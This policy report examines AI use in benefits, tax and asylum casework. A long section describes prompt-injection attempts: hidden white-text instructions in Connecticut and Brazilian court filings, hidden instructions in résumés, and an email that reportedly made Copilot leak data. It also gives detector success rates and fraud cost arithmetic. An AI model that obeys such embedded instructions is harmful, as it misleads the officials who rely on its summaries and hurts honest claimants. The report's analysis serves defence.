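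The IRS has used agents before. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) quoted an executive at Salesforce, the software company that supplied them, as saying that the agents may not make final decisions or pay out money. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but the limits match Clifford's.

IRS policy requires an independent review of every "high-impact" use of AI and oversight of high-impact pilots, so the protection depends on how the agency classifies this one. GAO counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and 61% of the 126 were still in development. By September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

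### Asylum summaries in Britain

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, already uses language models on live asylum cases. Like officials who pay claims, its asylum officials read a long file and decide whether the person's account meets the rules. One tool summarises the transcript of the asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Another, a chat-style search, finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in the applicant's country.

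The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). It ran two eight-week trials of the summaries, with 60 caseworkers using them in the first and 45 in the second, and 15 working without them. Caseworkers with a summary spent 23 minutes less reviewing the transcript, a saving of about a third. It ran one trial of the search tool between October and December, with 50 caseworkers using it and 30 working without it, and the tool saved 37 minutes a case. Reviewers who sampled the decisions found about the same quality with and without the tools.

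These are the most detailed figures any of the agencies here has published, but they have weaknesses. The caseworkers logged their own times, and the ministry chose the offices because they were available. The finding on quality has a more serious weakness, because specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore showed only that decisions did not suffer after specialists had removed the bad summaries.

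The live service does not have that filter. The search tool went to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, and the summaries followed in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries between April and July, and that the error rate in this sample was higher than in the pilot. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but it drew its findings from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. Illingworth's blog post *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) gives the numbers as 45 failures in 203 summaries, or 22%. The ministry has not published its marking form, so a "failure" may include smaller faults than those for which specialists removed summaries in the pilot. Even if half of the failures were trivial, the live rate would be above the pilot's 9%.

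The ministry says the summary never replaces the file. The minister Alex Norris told MPs in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. The reading rule is a safeguard if caseworkers follow it, but the time saved raises the question of whether they do. Caseworkers may have used the summary to refresh their memory of an interview they already knew, as some told the evaluators, or some may have read less of the transcript. The evaluation used interviews with caseworkers to find out whether they relied on the tool too much, and people are not reliable judges of their own reliance on a tool.

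The pilot version also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, which made summaries harder to check. Open Rights Group found that the ministry does not tell people when it has used AI to summarise their case, so applicants cannot point out errors such as a wrong date or a mistake about a relative.

The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit of its OpenAI-based asylum tools, according to the group. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reported that the official inspector of borders and immigration may look into the tools next year. The inspector had already found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one tool "were varied".

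### Systems with nobody in between

The Home Office also has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which ranks and assesses cases for staff. This is closer to recommending than to summarising. Chiusi (2026) calls the tool opaque in *Automated Discrimination*, written for Open Rights Group.

Software can go further and refuse an application without a caseworker. Visitors who do not need a visa for Britain must usually get an electronic travel authorisation, and the system that issues them relies on the ministry's digital records. Lawyers have seen clients refused over old visa refusals that should not have counted, according to the International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system*. Mistakes in the records can also lead to refusals. Both problems can occur without a language model. Michigan's MiDAS also went wrong by applying a fixed rule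 to poor data.

The IRS's chatbots answer taxpayers' questions without an employee. They cannot grant refunds, but wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect returns (Cohn, 2026, *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*). TIGTA, the IRS's watchdog, found the agency's chatbot data too unreliable to show whether the chatbots worked (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). The IRS will extend an AI agent once it has proved successful, and the chatbots are a poor precedent for judging that.

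### Fewer staff and longer queues

The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. It hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount hardly changed, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). Victims of identity theft waited an average of 20 months in 2025 for the agency to resolve their cases, Bloomberg Law's *IRS Prevents Loss of $7 Billion With Identity Theft Detection* reported. An agency with so few staff and such long delays has an obvious reason to try an AI agent that reads letters.

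The same cuts make AI harder to run well. One IRS research and analytics group told GAO that it had lost 63 employees. GAO recommended that the agency work out which skills it needs for AI and plan how to fill the gaps, and the IRS agreed. Paper is another obstacle. The agency had hoped to process returns mostly without it in 2026, but FedScoop reported that the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the IRS, called that goal "unattainable" because of problems with vendors.

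Agencies under this kind of pressure tend to report time saved, and the result can depend on which time they measure. The Social Security Administration (2025) announced that the average wait on its national phone line had fallen from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September. Its inspector general confirmed that the published figures were accurate, but Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reported that the same audit found longer waits than those figures suggested. The average wait also doesn't show how much automation contributed to the drop or whether callers got their problems solved.

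### The Medicaid deadline

American states face the most pressing deadline. A 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or that they qualify for an exemption. The rule applies to about 20 million people covered through states' expansion of the programme. From 1 January 2027, 42 states and Washington DC must check whether people meet the requirement when they apply and at least every six months afterwards.

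States had little time to prepare for the Medicaid work requirement. In a survey conducted between January and March 2026 and reported in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026), 29 of 43 jurisdictions said they lacked time to connect new sources of data and 22 said they lacked staff. States were also still waiting for the federal definition of "medically frail", one of the main exemptions. CMS published its rule, *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule*, on 1 June 2026. According to CBPP's *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*, states then had to notify enrollees by the end of August and have their systems ready for testing late in the year.

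#### Mostly ordinary software

Most of the checking will not involve a language model. States plan to check enrollees against records they already use, such as food assistance files (31 states) and quarterly wage reports (25 states). Officials in eight states told Tolbert and colleagues that they expected data matching to settle the status of 60% to 80% of current enrollees. If that held for all 20 million, states would have to establish the status of 4 to 8 million people another way, and check most of them again within six months. This group includes gig workers and people whose illness is too recent to appear in the state's records.

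AI is meant to help with this remainder. Only six states said in the survey that they planned to use it: Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Another 21 had not decided. Five of the six wanted to use it to process documents and improve data matching. New Mexico said it would use AI to help verify pay stubs, volunteers' timesheets and college class schedules, according to Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI*. New Mexico officials insist that "AI is not making decisions", according to Hoodline's *Sooner State Bets on Bots to Police Medicaid Work Rules* (2026). Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma planned to let AI deal directly with enrollees and help them find and upload documents, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements*.

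Language models are well suited to reading scanned pay stubs, provided they pass doubtful cases to staff. Mello and Nagireddy, quoted in Stanford FSI's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully*, see more risk in judgments such as whether a person is medically frail. Maryland and New Mexico plan to use AI for the narrower task of searching medical claims for relevant codes. But people without those codes may still be frail, and new applicants have no Medicaid claims to search.

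#### Six more months

States are now hurrying to build a check, whereas in 2020 they hurried to pay people, so the more immediate danger is that honest people will lose their coverage. When Arkansas tried Medicaid work rules in 2018, more than 18,000 people were dropped, mostly because they had not filed the paperwork correctly in time. After the 2025 law also extended work rules for food assistance, the number of people receiving it in Arizona fell by about half, and state officials blamed their own difficulties in putting the new requirements into practice, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

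States can soften this by relying on self-certification, which federal rules allow for the first year. At least six states want documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, told KFF Health News that "documentation is critical". New penalties for improper payments also give states a reason to be strict when a case is unclear.

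In November 2026 the administration offered states a delay. They must still start checking in January, but need not cut anyone off until 1 July 2027. The administration describes the delay as a chance for states to fine-tune their systems. States have until 11 December to decide, and about a dozen have said they will accept. Iowa, which was due to begin on 1 December, declined. A state that accepts can run its software on real cases for six months and compare the results with what its staff find, before a mistake causes anyone to lose their insurance. By comparison, the Home Office tested its summaries for sixteen weeks.

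## How applicants and criminals exploit AI in casework

An AI agent that reads claimants' letters, like the one in the IRS pilot, gets much of its information from people who want a particular answer. A dishonest claimant can add text to a letter or payslip that is meant for the software, not the employee. This is prompt injection, an attempt to change what an AI system does by placing text in material it reads.

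Prompt injection can work because a language model receives the agency's instructions and the claimant's documents as one stream of text. The American lawyers Bush and Gray (2026) explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that nothing inside the model reliably marks the documents as data. Suppose an agency has told its agent to summarise Dana's file and list any missing evidence. If a page in the file says that nothing is missing and that the summary should report this, the model may follow it as though the agency had written it. False figures could fool older screening software, but a sentence in a payslip could not change its rules.

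AI is more exposed to this kind of exploitation in casework than in most other uses, because a claimant gains directly from how an agent summarises a claim. The author of a news article rarely gains from how a chatbot summarises it. In *ResumeShield*, a study of hiring software, Barach (2026) calls it a structural weakness that "the subject of the evaluation supplies the input to the evaluator".

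An attacker may want something other than a payment. *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), guidance from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees Brazil's courts, lists distorted summaries, missing arguments, changed priorities and leaks of restricted information among the possible effects. Bush and Gray think the danger is greatest when an agent can see sensitive data, reads documents from outsiders and can send messages out. They cite a 2025 incident in which a malicious email reportedly made Microsoft's Copilot assistant pass on company data without anyone noticing. A claims agent that could look up other people's records and write to claimants would have all three features, and the records it leaked could be used for further identity theft.

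### Hidden instructions in court filings

Courts have documented these attempts best because judges publish their reasons. In late July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed motions in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group. The motions contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model reading them to agree with the motions and to treat a court clerk's earlier ruling as a mistake to correct. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the filings on paper, according to Bush and Gray.

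The court ordered the plaintiff to explain and warned against hiding text. The plaintiff then hid more, including a link to a cartoon clip (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). The plaintiff said that the instructions were an audit of whether the court really reviewed its filings, and that the later messages were a joke, but Spader did not believe this. Connecticut's new court rules on AI did not cover the plaintiff's conduct, because they deal with unreliable output, such as invented citations, and the plaintiff had tampered with the input. Spader instead used the court's inherent authority to withdraw the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so the plaintiff can continue the case only on paper. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August at length. Bush and Gray believe it is the first American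 sanction for prompt injection aimed at a court.

The plaintiff told Koebler that it was hard to see any harm, because either the court used no AI and nothing happened, or it did use AI and the audit had found it. The second claim is doubtful, because an AI tool that followed the instruction would have produced a favourable summary, and neither the judge nor the other side would have known why. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the case is evidence that people will try this, but not that it works.

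Brazil's cases are more informative because some of its courts do use AI to read filings. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in the state of Pará fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their client's claim for hiding an instruction for AI in the filing, which demanded only superficial scrutiny. The claim was worth R$842,500, according to an article published by OAB-MT, a state branch of the Brazilian bar association, so the fine was about R$84,250, or $16,000. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the court's own AI flagged the text. The client still won part of the case because the employer did not defend it.

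Other cases followed within five months. In June, a judge in Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). A labour court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer after its AI tool, Galileu, detected a hidden instruction, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that by October Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for the same practice. The lawyer was defending someone charged over the attacks on government buildings of 8 January 2023.

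Encouragingly, software caught at least two of these attempts, but we know about all of them because they failed. An instruction that worked would probably leave behind a summary that looked normal, so these cases cannot show how often the trick succeeds. Techdirt's *prompt injection* page mentions informal tests by American lawyers in which some models flagged hidden text and others did not.

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça told Brazilian courts in June that hidden instructions in documents were no longer a hypothetical threat. It advised them to treat every document from a party as untrusted, separate visible text from hidden text, and keep the hidden text as evidence. It also doubted two common safeguards. Filters on the AI's output can stop it leaking a password, but they will not catch a summary that reads as impartial after a hidden instruction has shaped it. Human review can become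 a formality when there are many cases, unless the reviewer can trace each statement to its source. The Home Office's pilot summaries did not allow this.

### What 200,000 résumés contained

Job applications give a better idea of how common hidden text is. Many employers now use language models to sort résumés, and applicants know it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their program first looked for text that a person could not see, and a language model then judged whether someone had hidden it on purpose.

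| | hireEZ's matching product | Employers' application systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Flagged résumés that hid only keywords or qualifications | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Flagged résumés that hid instructions to the AI | 9.5% | 4.3% |

About 1% of résumés had hidden text, but that figure is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of the program's flags by hand, about 86% were right, and most of the others were harmless leftovers, such as decorative text or fragments of a watermark. They describe 1% as a conservative lower bound. They also read 100 résumés that the program had passed and found no hidden text, but if the program had missed one in every 100, a sample of that size would still contain none more than a third of the time (0.99^100).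 The true share could therefore plausibly be twice as high.

The share of such résumés peaked and then fell, although the paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase in the practice over the past one to two years. In the longer series, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and dropped to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the shorter series, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. But the estimated monthly number of these résumés in hireEZ's matching product kept growing, because total applications rose faster than the share fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall, but they did not test either idea.

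I estimate from the table that only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions to the AI. The rest hid lists of skills or invented experience, which people were already doing in 2019 to get past keyword searches. Most of what the study counts is therefore an old way of getting past filters by lying that also works on language models.

#### Catching it without accusing honest people

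Zhang and colleagues also tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 had hidden text. One detector found only seven of the 100, and another found five. The third found 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 résumés without hidden text. These tools look for the wording of an instruction, and a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. The researchers' own program did much better because it compares what a person sees with what the software reads, and it would cost only about $20 to run on all 200,000 résumés.

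Even so, about one in seven of its flags was wrong. An agency that treated hidden text as proof of fraud would accuse some people who had only used an odd template, much as MiDAS accused people because it had averaged their wages. Barach recommends sending flagged documents to a person and never rejecting them automatically.

### Keeping instructions apart from evidence

Detecting hidden text matters less if the model will not follow it. Barach built a standard set of test cases to compare filters with another defence, channel separation. The software puts the applicant's text in a separate, marked area and tells the model never to follow instructions found there.

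The benchmark had 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained an injected instruction. Half of the instructions used well-known phrasings and half used paraphrases chosen to get past the filter. Barach counted an attack as successful only if it changed the outcome, for instance by raising the applicant's score by more than 10 points out of 100.

| Defence | Share of the 72 attacks that worked |
|---|---|
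| None | 100% |
| Deleting known phrasings | 61.1% |
| Deleting text that a reader would not see | 33.3% |
| All filters together | 16.7% |
| Separation alone | 0% |

The zero was built into the test. Barach used a simple program that imitates a language model rather than a real one, and its rules make it obey instructions in the agency's area and ignore those in the applicant's area. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to be fooled some of the time, but argues that separation would still rank ahead of filters. That is plausible, though the ranking also partly results from the same built-in rule.

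*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on real agents that hidden instructions succeeded 0% to 0.7% of the time against leading defences, but that false data posing as trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time. The tests covered agents that browse the web and write code, among others, but none that handle claims. If the 0.7% rate applied to claims, a thief who sent 1,000 with hidden instructions could expect about seven to get through. The 50% rate is more worrying for an agency, because a claims agent has to know which facts came from the employer and which from the claimant.

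Barach's detector found 68 of the 72 injected résumés, and the four it missed all had the instruction in plain view. Barach concludes that attackers face a dilemma, because software can detect a hidden instruction and a person can read a visible one. This is a good argument for résumés, which somebody usually opens before offering an interview. In casework, it holds only if an employee looks at the document itself. If staff read only the agent's summary, a visible instruction is as safe for the attacker as a hidden one.

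### From hiring to benefits

These documented attempts all targeted courts or employers, not benefits agencies. Some of what they show should still apply to benefits, because claimants, like job applicants, write or choose most of the documents in their own files, and the software that reads those files has the same weakness. If claimants hid instructions as often as job applicants do, an agency that received a million documents a year would get about 700 with hidden instructions.

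A résumé that fools the software earns only an interview, where a person can catch the deception, but a claim that fools it may earn money. A thief also has less to lose than a licensed lawyer or a plaintiff in open court. Somebody claiming under 300 stolen names could try variations of a trick 300 times and learn which worked, as the health insurance fraudsters Sparrow describes did with test claims.

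An agency can often check a claim against records the claimant didn't write. Hidden text in a payslip is useless if the software takes the wage from the employer's report. Prompt injection therefore matters most for claims that data matching can't check, which are also the claims that agencies want AI to read.

### Surges of AI-written requests

AI can strain a claims office even if nobody tampers with anything. A person who would once have given up on a complaint or an appeal can now have a chatbot write it in minutes. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which a surge in the number or complexity of requests was attributed to AI use.

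The study covered 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services, further rounds of the model researched and challenged most of them, and the first author reviewed the results. A service counted only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in 20 of the proposed services met all three criteria.

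In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write text and did everything else by hand. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Nineteen cases concerned courts and legal services, and nine concerned benefits.

Some of Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, reported 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. People whose claims were worth a lot of money had become more likely to contest a refusal, though there is no evidence that they won more often.

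Schmitz and colleagues stress that the study cannot show that AI caused any of these surges, or how common they are. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Officials can recognise AI-written letters but not AI-completed forms, so the 87% may overstate the importance of letters. Agencies may also blame AI for backlogs that have other causes.

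#### Honest requests and the fraud queue

Most of the cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, though a few were organised campaigns, such as mass freedom of information requests and challenges to voters' registrations. Many of the ordinary people benefit from being able to use AI. Spader punished the Connecticut plaintiff but was glad that people who cannot afford a lawyer can now put a readable document before a court. AI may also help eligible people who never claim benefits, a problem that has long worried agencies.

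Honest requests can help thieves by taking up the time of the staff who check claims, as false claims did at HMRC's tax credits portal in 2005. Suppose an office has just enough staff to examine the 1,000 doubtful claims it receives each week. If that number rises by 55%, as cases did at those German courts, 550 claims a week go unexamined. The office must either pay them unchecked or make everyone wait. If it pays them, more fraudulent claims can get through even if thieves do nothing new.

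Governments in the 84 cases have mostly responded in small ways. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, and in 14 they made it harder to send a request. Japan, for example, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered charging for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to stop most surges and to be the usual response, because agencies can add them quickly. But fees and compulsory appointments are most likely to deter poor people and those who struggle with computers, and may not deter organised thieves at all.

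Schmitz and colleagues think the services most at risk are those that are worth a lot of money but that complicated paperwork has kept people from using, such as tax returns and court claims. Many disability benefits seem to fit this description. A limit of one claim per person helps if the agency can tell people apart, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services.

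### Forged evidence

In the closest documented abuse of a benefits agency, one of the 84 cases, people in Brazil tried to get temporary disability benefit with medical certificates they had made with AI. The government responded by using AI tools to improve its detection of fakes.

GAO's invented insurance applicants showed that forgery did not need AI. But AI probably makes forgeries cheaper and more varied, since a language model can word every certificate differently and avoid the similarities a clerk might notice. The bank accounts, addresses and phone numbers that thieves reuse are harder to vary.

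Chad Bungard, of the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office, said in September 2026 that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud" (Graham, 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). He said the government was also turning to AI, to fight fraud.

Thieves can also fake voices, as insurance brokers have reportedly done on calls to the federal marketplace. Copied voices are most dangerous to services that rely on recognising a caller's voice.

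Faked faces matter more, because checking faces is one of the few controls with good evidence behind it. But that evidence comes from the pandemic unemployment programmes in 2020 and 2021. Image and video generators have improved greatly since then, so the same check might stop fewer thieves today. The Education Department's live video calls with student aid applicants also depend on seeing a face on a screen. In-person interviews are much harder to fake, but an agency cannot easily offer them to everybody during a surge, as DWP found in 2020.

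None of the defences against prompt injection helps with a forged document whose false claim is in plain view. Barach points out that separation cannot solve this, because the software is correctly treating the text as evidence. An agent can accurately report the contents of a forged pay stub. A forger could use a chatbot to produce any of the documents that New Mexico wants AI to help verify for Medicaid. The state can check many of the pay stubs against employers' wage reports, but it often has nothing to check a volunteer's timesheet against, so somebody has to contact the charity.

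## Does speed explain the losses? The cases compared

Thieves can use AI as easily against an agency that spent four years building its service as against one that spent two weeks, so it matters which kind of speed, if any, helped them in the past. The table compares the main cases of theft with one programme that launched very fast and lost little to known fraud. It leaves out Michigan and the Netherlands, where the agencies themselves did most of the harm.

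| Case | Launch time | Payment time | Control gap | Loss | What ended the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electronic tax refunds | 4 years, with a pilot | 2–3 weeks, later about 10 days | 1990 to 2017, with no wage check before most refunds | $37 million found in nine months of 1995; $5.2 billion to identity thieves in the 2013 season | Nothing has, but better filters and earlier wage reports reduced it |
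| British tax credits website | Not reported | Not reported | 39 months | About £55 million | HMRC closed the website |
| Universal Credit advances | Not reported | Days | 2018 to September 2019 | Tens of millions of pounds | A jobcentre interview, until March 2020 |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | 38 days on average | Varied; many people waited over a month | 9 months in law, longer in practice | $100–135 billion, including other unemployment benefits | Identity checks reduced it; the programme closed in 2021 |
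| Paycheck Protection loans | 7 days | Not reported | 9 months without general screening | $7 billion to $64 billion | The programme closed in 2021 |
| US health insurance subsidies | Over 3 years | Monthly, to the insurer | At least since 2018 | No reliable total | Nothing yet |
| US stimulus payments | 14 days, then 2 days, then none | Most people did not have to claim | 7 months with weak identity checks on one web form | Little known fraud; over $7 billion in possible errors | No large fraud to end |

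How quickly a program launched explains these losses poorly. Electronic tax filing and the insurance marketplaces took years to build and were still defrauded, while the stimulus payments had the shortest launch. The effect of payment speed is harder to judge because several agencies never reported it, but the IRS's paper and electronic refunds are good evidence that paying fast costs money when people check by hand.

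The control gap fits the cases best, but partly for a circular reason. After a fraud, investigators look for the missing check and always find one, so every defrauded programme will turn out to have had a control gap. The explanation is convincing only where somebody identified the missing check before the large losses, as happened in several of these cases. GAO recommended wage matching in 1992, the e-envoy's security rules came three years before the attack on tax credits, and the Labor Department's inspector general objected to self-certification in April 2020.

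The length of the gap does not predict the size of the loss either. The IRS went 27 years without an early wage check and lost far less than the states did in nine months.

### Stimulus payments under the same law

The CARES Act, which created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, also gave most American adults up to $1,200 each, plus $500 for each child under 17. The IRS used tax returns for 2018 or 2019 to work out who qualified, and sent the money to the bank account on the return. It also used records from Social Security and the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay many people who did not file returns, without requiring them to apply.

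According to TIGTA's *Implementation of Economic Impact Payments* (2021), the IRS sent the first payments 14 days after the President signed the law, while it was closing its offices because of COVID-19. Congress ordered two more rounds, and the IRS was faster each time. The figures for the last round come from TIGTA's *American Rescue Plan Act* (2022).

| | Spring 2020 | December 2020 | March 2021 |
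|---|---|---|---|
| Law signed | 27 March | 27 December | 11 March |
| First payments | 10 April | 29 December | 11 March |
| Number of payments | 168 million | 147 million | 175 million |
| Total | $280 billion | $142 billion | $408 billion |
| Paid to people who may not have qualified | $5.5 billion (2.0%) | No figure in these audits | $1.9 billion (0.5%) |

The three rounds of stimulus checks totaled $830 billion, nearly as much as the $888 billion paid in pandemic unemployment benefits. GAO's *Stimulus Checks* (2022) gives $931 billion for all direct payments to individuals, which seems to include monthly child tax credits. It puts the improper payment rate for the first round at around 2%.

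#### What went wrong

Most of the $5.5 billion went to people who had not asked for it, so those payments were not fraud. About $3.5 billion went to 2.2 million dead people. The IRS at first believed the law allowed this, then changed its mind and asked families to send the money back. In December 2020 Congress clarified that people who died during 2020 qualified, which covered about 830,000 of the 2.2 million.

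Another $1.4 billion went to or for people whom someone else had claimed as dependants, or for children who were too old. The IRS disputes $554 million of this because the children were young enough in the tax year it used.

The IRS recovered little. By October 2020, people had voluntarily returned about $80 million of the $5.5 billion, though banks and the postal service had sent back another $872 million in payments addressed to dead people.

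Errors fell in 2021 even though the IRS paid on the day the law was signed. In May 2020 it had programmed its computers to stop calculating payments for people its records listed as dead. This data match reduced its largest error, and only 9,592 payments in the 2021 round went to dead people.

The IRS did not fix the error that came from relying on people's own statements. A tax return has a box to tick if someone else can claim the filer as a dependant. In 2020 the IRS paid 269,384 people who should have ticked it but had not. TIGTA recommended checking the box against a database the IRS already kept of Social Security numbers that appeared on more than one return. The IRS refused, partly because the check would stop an honest payment if someone had wrongly claimed the filer. In 2021 it paid 364,312 people who had wrongly left the box empty.

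#### The web form

On 10 April 2020 the IRS opened a web form for people who did not normally file tax returns, which gave thieves one obvious way in. Krebs on Security (2020), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, examined the form the same day. The form asked for a name, address, birth date, Social Security number and bank account, and a mobile phone that could receive a text message. Most other checks seemed to be optional. Applicants could leave the driving licence fields blank if they had no licence, and could enter an income of zero if they had filed no return the year before. Criminal shops sold Social Security numbers and birth dates for a few dollars a record.

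A thief needed much the same information for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, and the IRS form opened within the same few weeks. By the time it closed in November, the IRS had accepted 8.5 million returns through it. The agency's filters flagged 457,325 stimulus-related returns as questionable, and staff had by then found 38,273 of them fraudulent. TIGTA estimated that stopping these saved nearly $46 million.

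Neither the IRS nor TIGTA estimated how much fraud got past the filters, so the true total could be many times larger. But even if all 8.5 million returns had been frauds worth $1,200 each, the loss would have been $10.2 billion, under 4% of that round. GAO estimated that fraud took 11% to 15% of pandemic unemployment benefits.

#### Why the same thieves got less

The main difference is who started the payment. For most recipients, the IRS decided whom to pay and where to send the money, using records made before anyone knew there would be a stimulus. These payments did not require claims, so a thief could not collect them by submitting 300 false ones. The missing check for dead people was a weakness, but an outsider could not easily profit from it because the money went to the dead person's account or address.

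The IRS also had a single national list and a rule of one payment per person. A stolen identity was therefore worth at most $1,200, plus anything for children, and nothing if the IRS had already paid its owner. By contrast, the likely fraudsters in the Labor Department's sample received about $18,600 each in six months, and a thief could use one identity in several states.

The comparison shows that a short launch does not by itself lead to large-scale theft. It cannot show which of the other differences mattered most, because they occurred together. Haste may still have caused harm. In its hurry, the IRS did not use an existing program meant to stop many refunds going to one bank account, and 8,793 accounts received four or more payments. Many of these were temporary accounts that tax preparers use to collect their fees. In December 2020 a data error sent nearly 13 million payments to such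 accounts, and many honest people had to wait while banks returned the money.

People the IRS did not know about did worst. GAO lists people who don't file tax returns or have no bank account, families of mixed immigration status and homeless people among those likely to have trouble getting paid on time. In May 2021 TIGTA identified as many as 10 million people who might have been eligible for payments. Many could claim later on a tax return, and by late May 2021 the IRS had processed 26.3 million returns claiming $39.2 billion, according to TIGTA's *Processing of Recovery Rebate Credit Claims During the 2021 Filing Season* (2022). Some of those payments were potentially improper too. The most recent audit, TIGTA's *Recovery Rebate Credit Payments Were Issued to 300,000 Ineligible Taxpayers* (2026), covers credits for the 2021 round. Accounting Today's *IRS sent $447.8M in RRC payments to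 ineligible taxpayers* puts the total at $447.8 million.

Morse recommends a similar method for emergency funds, paying first the people who most clearly meet the programme's criteria. The Paycheck Protection Program instead began first-come, first-served, which favoured businesses with better resources. In February 2021 it reserved two weeks for employers with fewer than 20 staff, because they had a stronger claim of need. But the neediest applicants are not always the easiest to verify. The IRS could start with people it was sure about because nearly everyone qualified, whereas a hardship fund often serves people with few records.

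### The attacker's arithmetic

A thief who can send claims will keep sending them as long as they pay:

profit per claim = success rate × benefit − cost per claim

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a benefit is worth $2,000 and each false claim costs a thief $50 in stolen data, bank accounts and time. If 5% of the claims succeed, the average claim brings in $100, a profit of $50. If a new check cuts the success rate to 2%, the average claim brings in $40 and loses $10, so a sensible thief stops.

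Now suppose that AI fills in the forms and writes the supporting letters, and the cost of a claim falls to $5. At a 2% success rate, the same claim makes an average profit of $35. The check works as well as before, but it no longer stops the attack, because that would now require a success rate below 0.25% instead of 2.5%.

The cost probably cannot fall to zero, because AI mostly removes the labour. Krebs's price of a few dollars a record covers only the data, and a thief also needs phones that receive texts and bank accounts that accept the money. The formula also leaves out the risk of prison, which was low but not zero for thieves who robbed pandemic programmes.

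Some of a thief's costs, such as learning the rules and making a convincing payslip template, don't depend on the number of claims. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that fixed costs like these lead attackers to concentrate on widely used software, and that AI agents lower them enough to make small, poorly maintained systems worth attacking. The same logic could apply to small benefits. Suppose a city rent fund pays $500 per claim, and a thief can send 1,000 claims at $5 each before anybody notices. At a 5% success rate, the thief collects $25,000 and spends $5,000 on claims. If learning the scheme costs $30,000, the thief loses $10,000 overall. If AI cuts that cost to $3,000, the thief makes $17,000. A city that had never been defrauded might credit its controls, when thieves had stayed away only because the fund was too small to be worth attacking.

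#### What an extra six weeks costs

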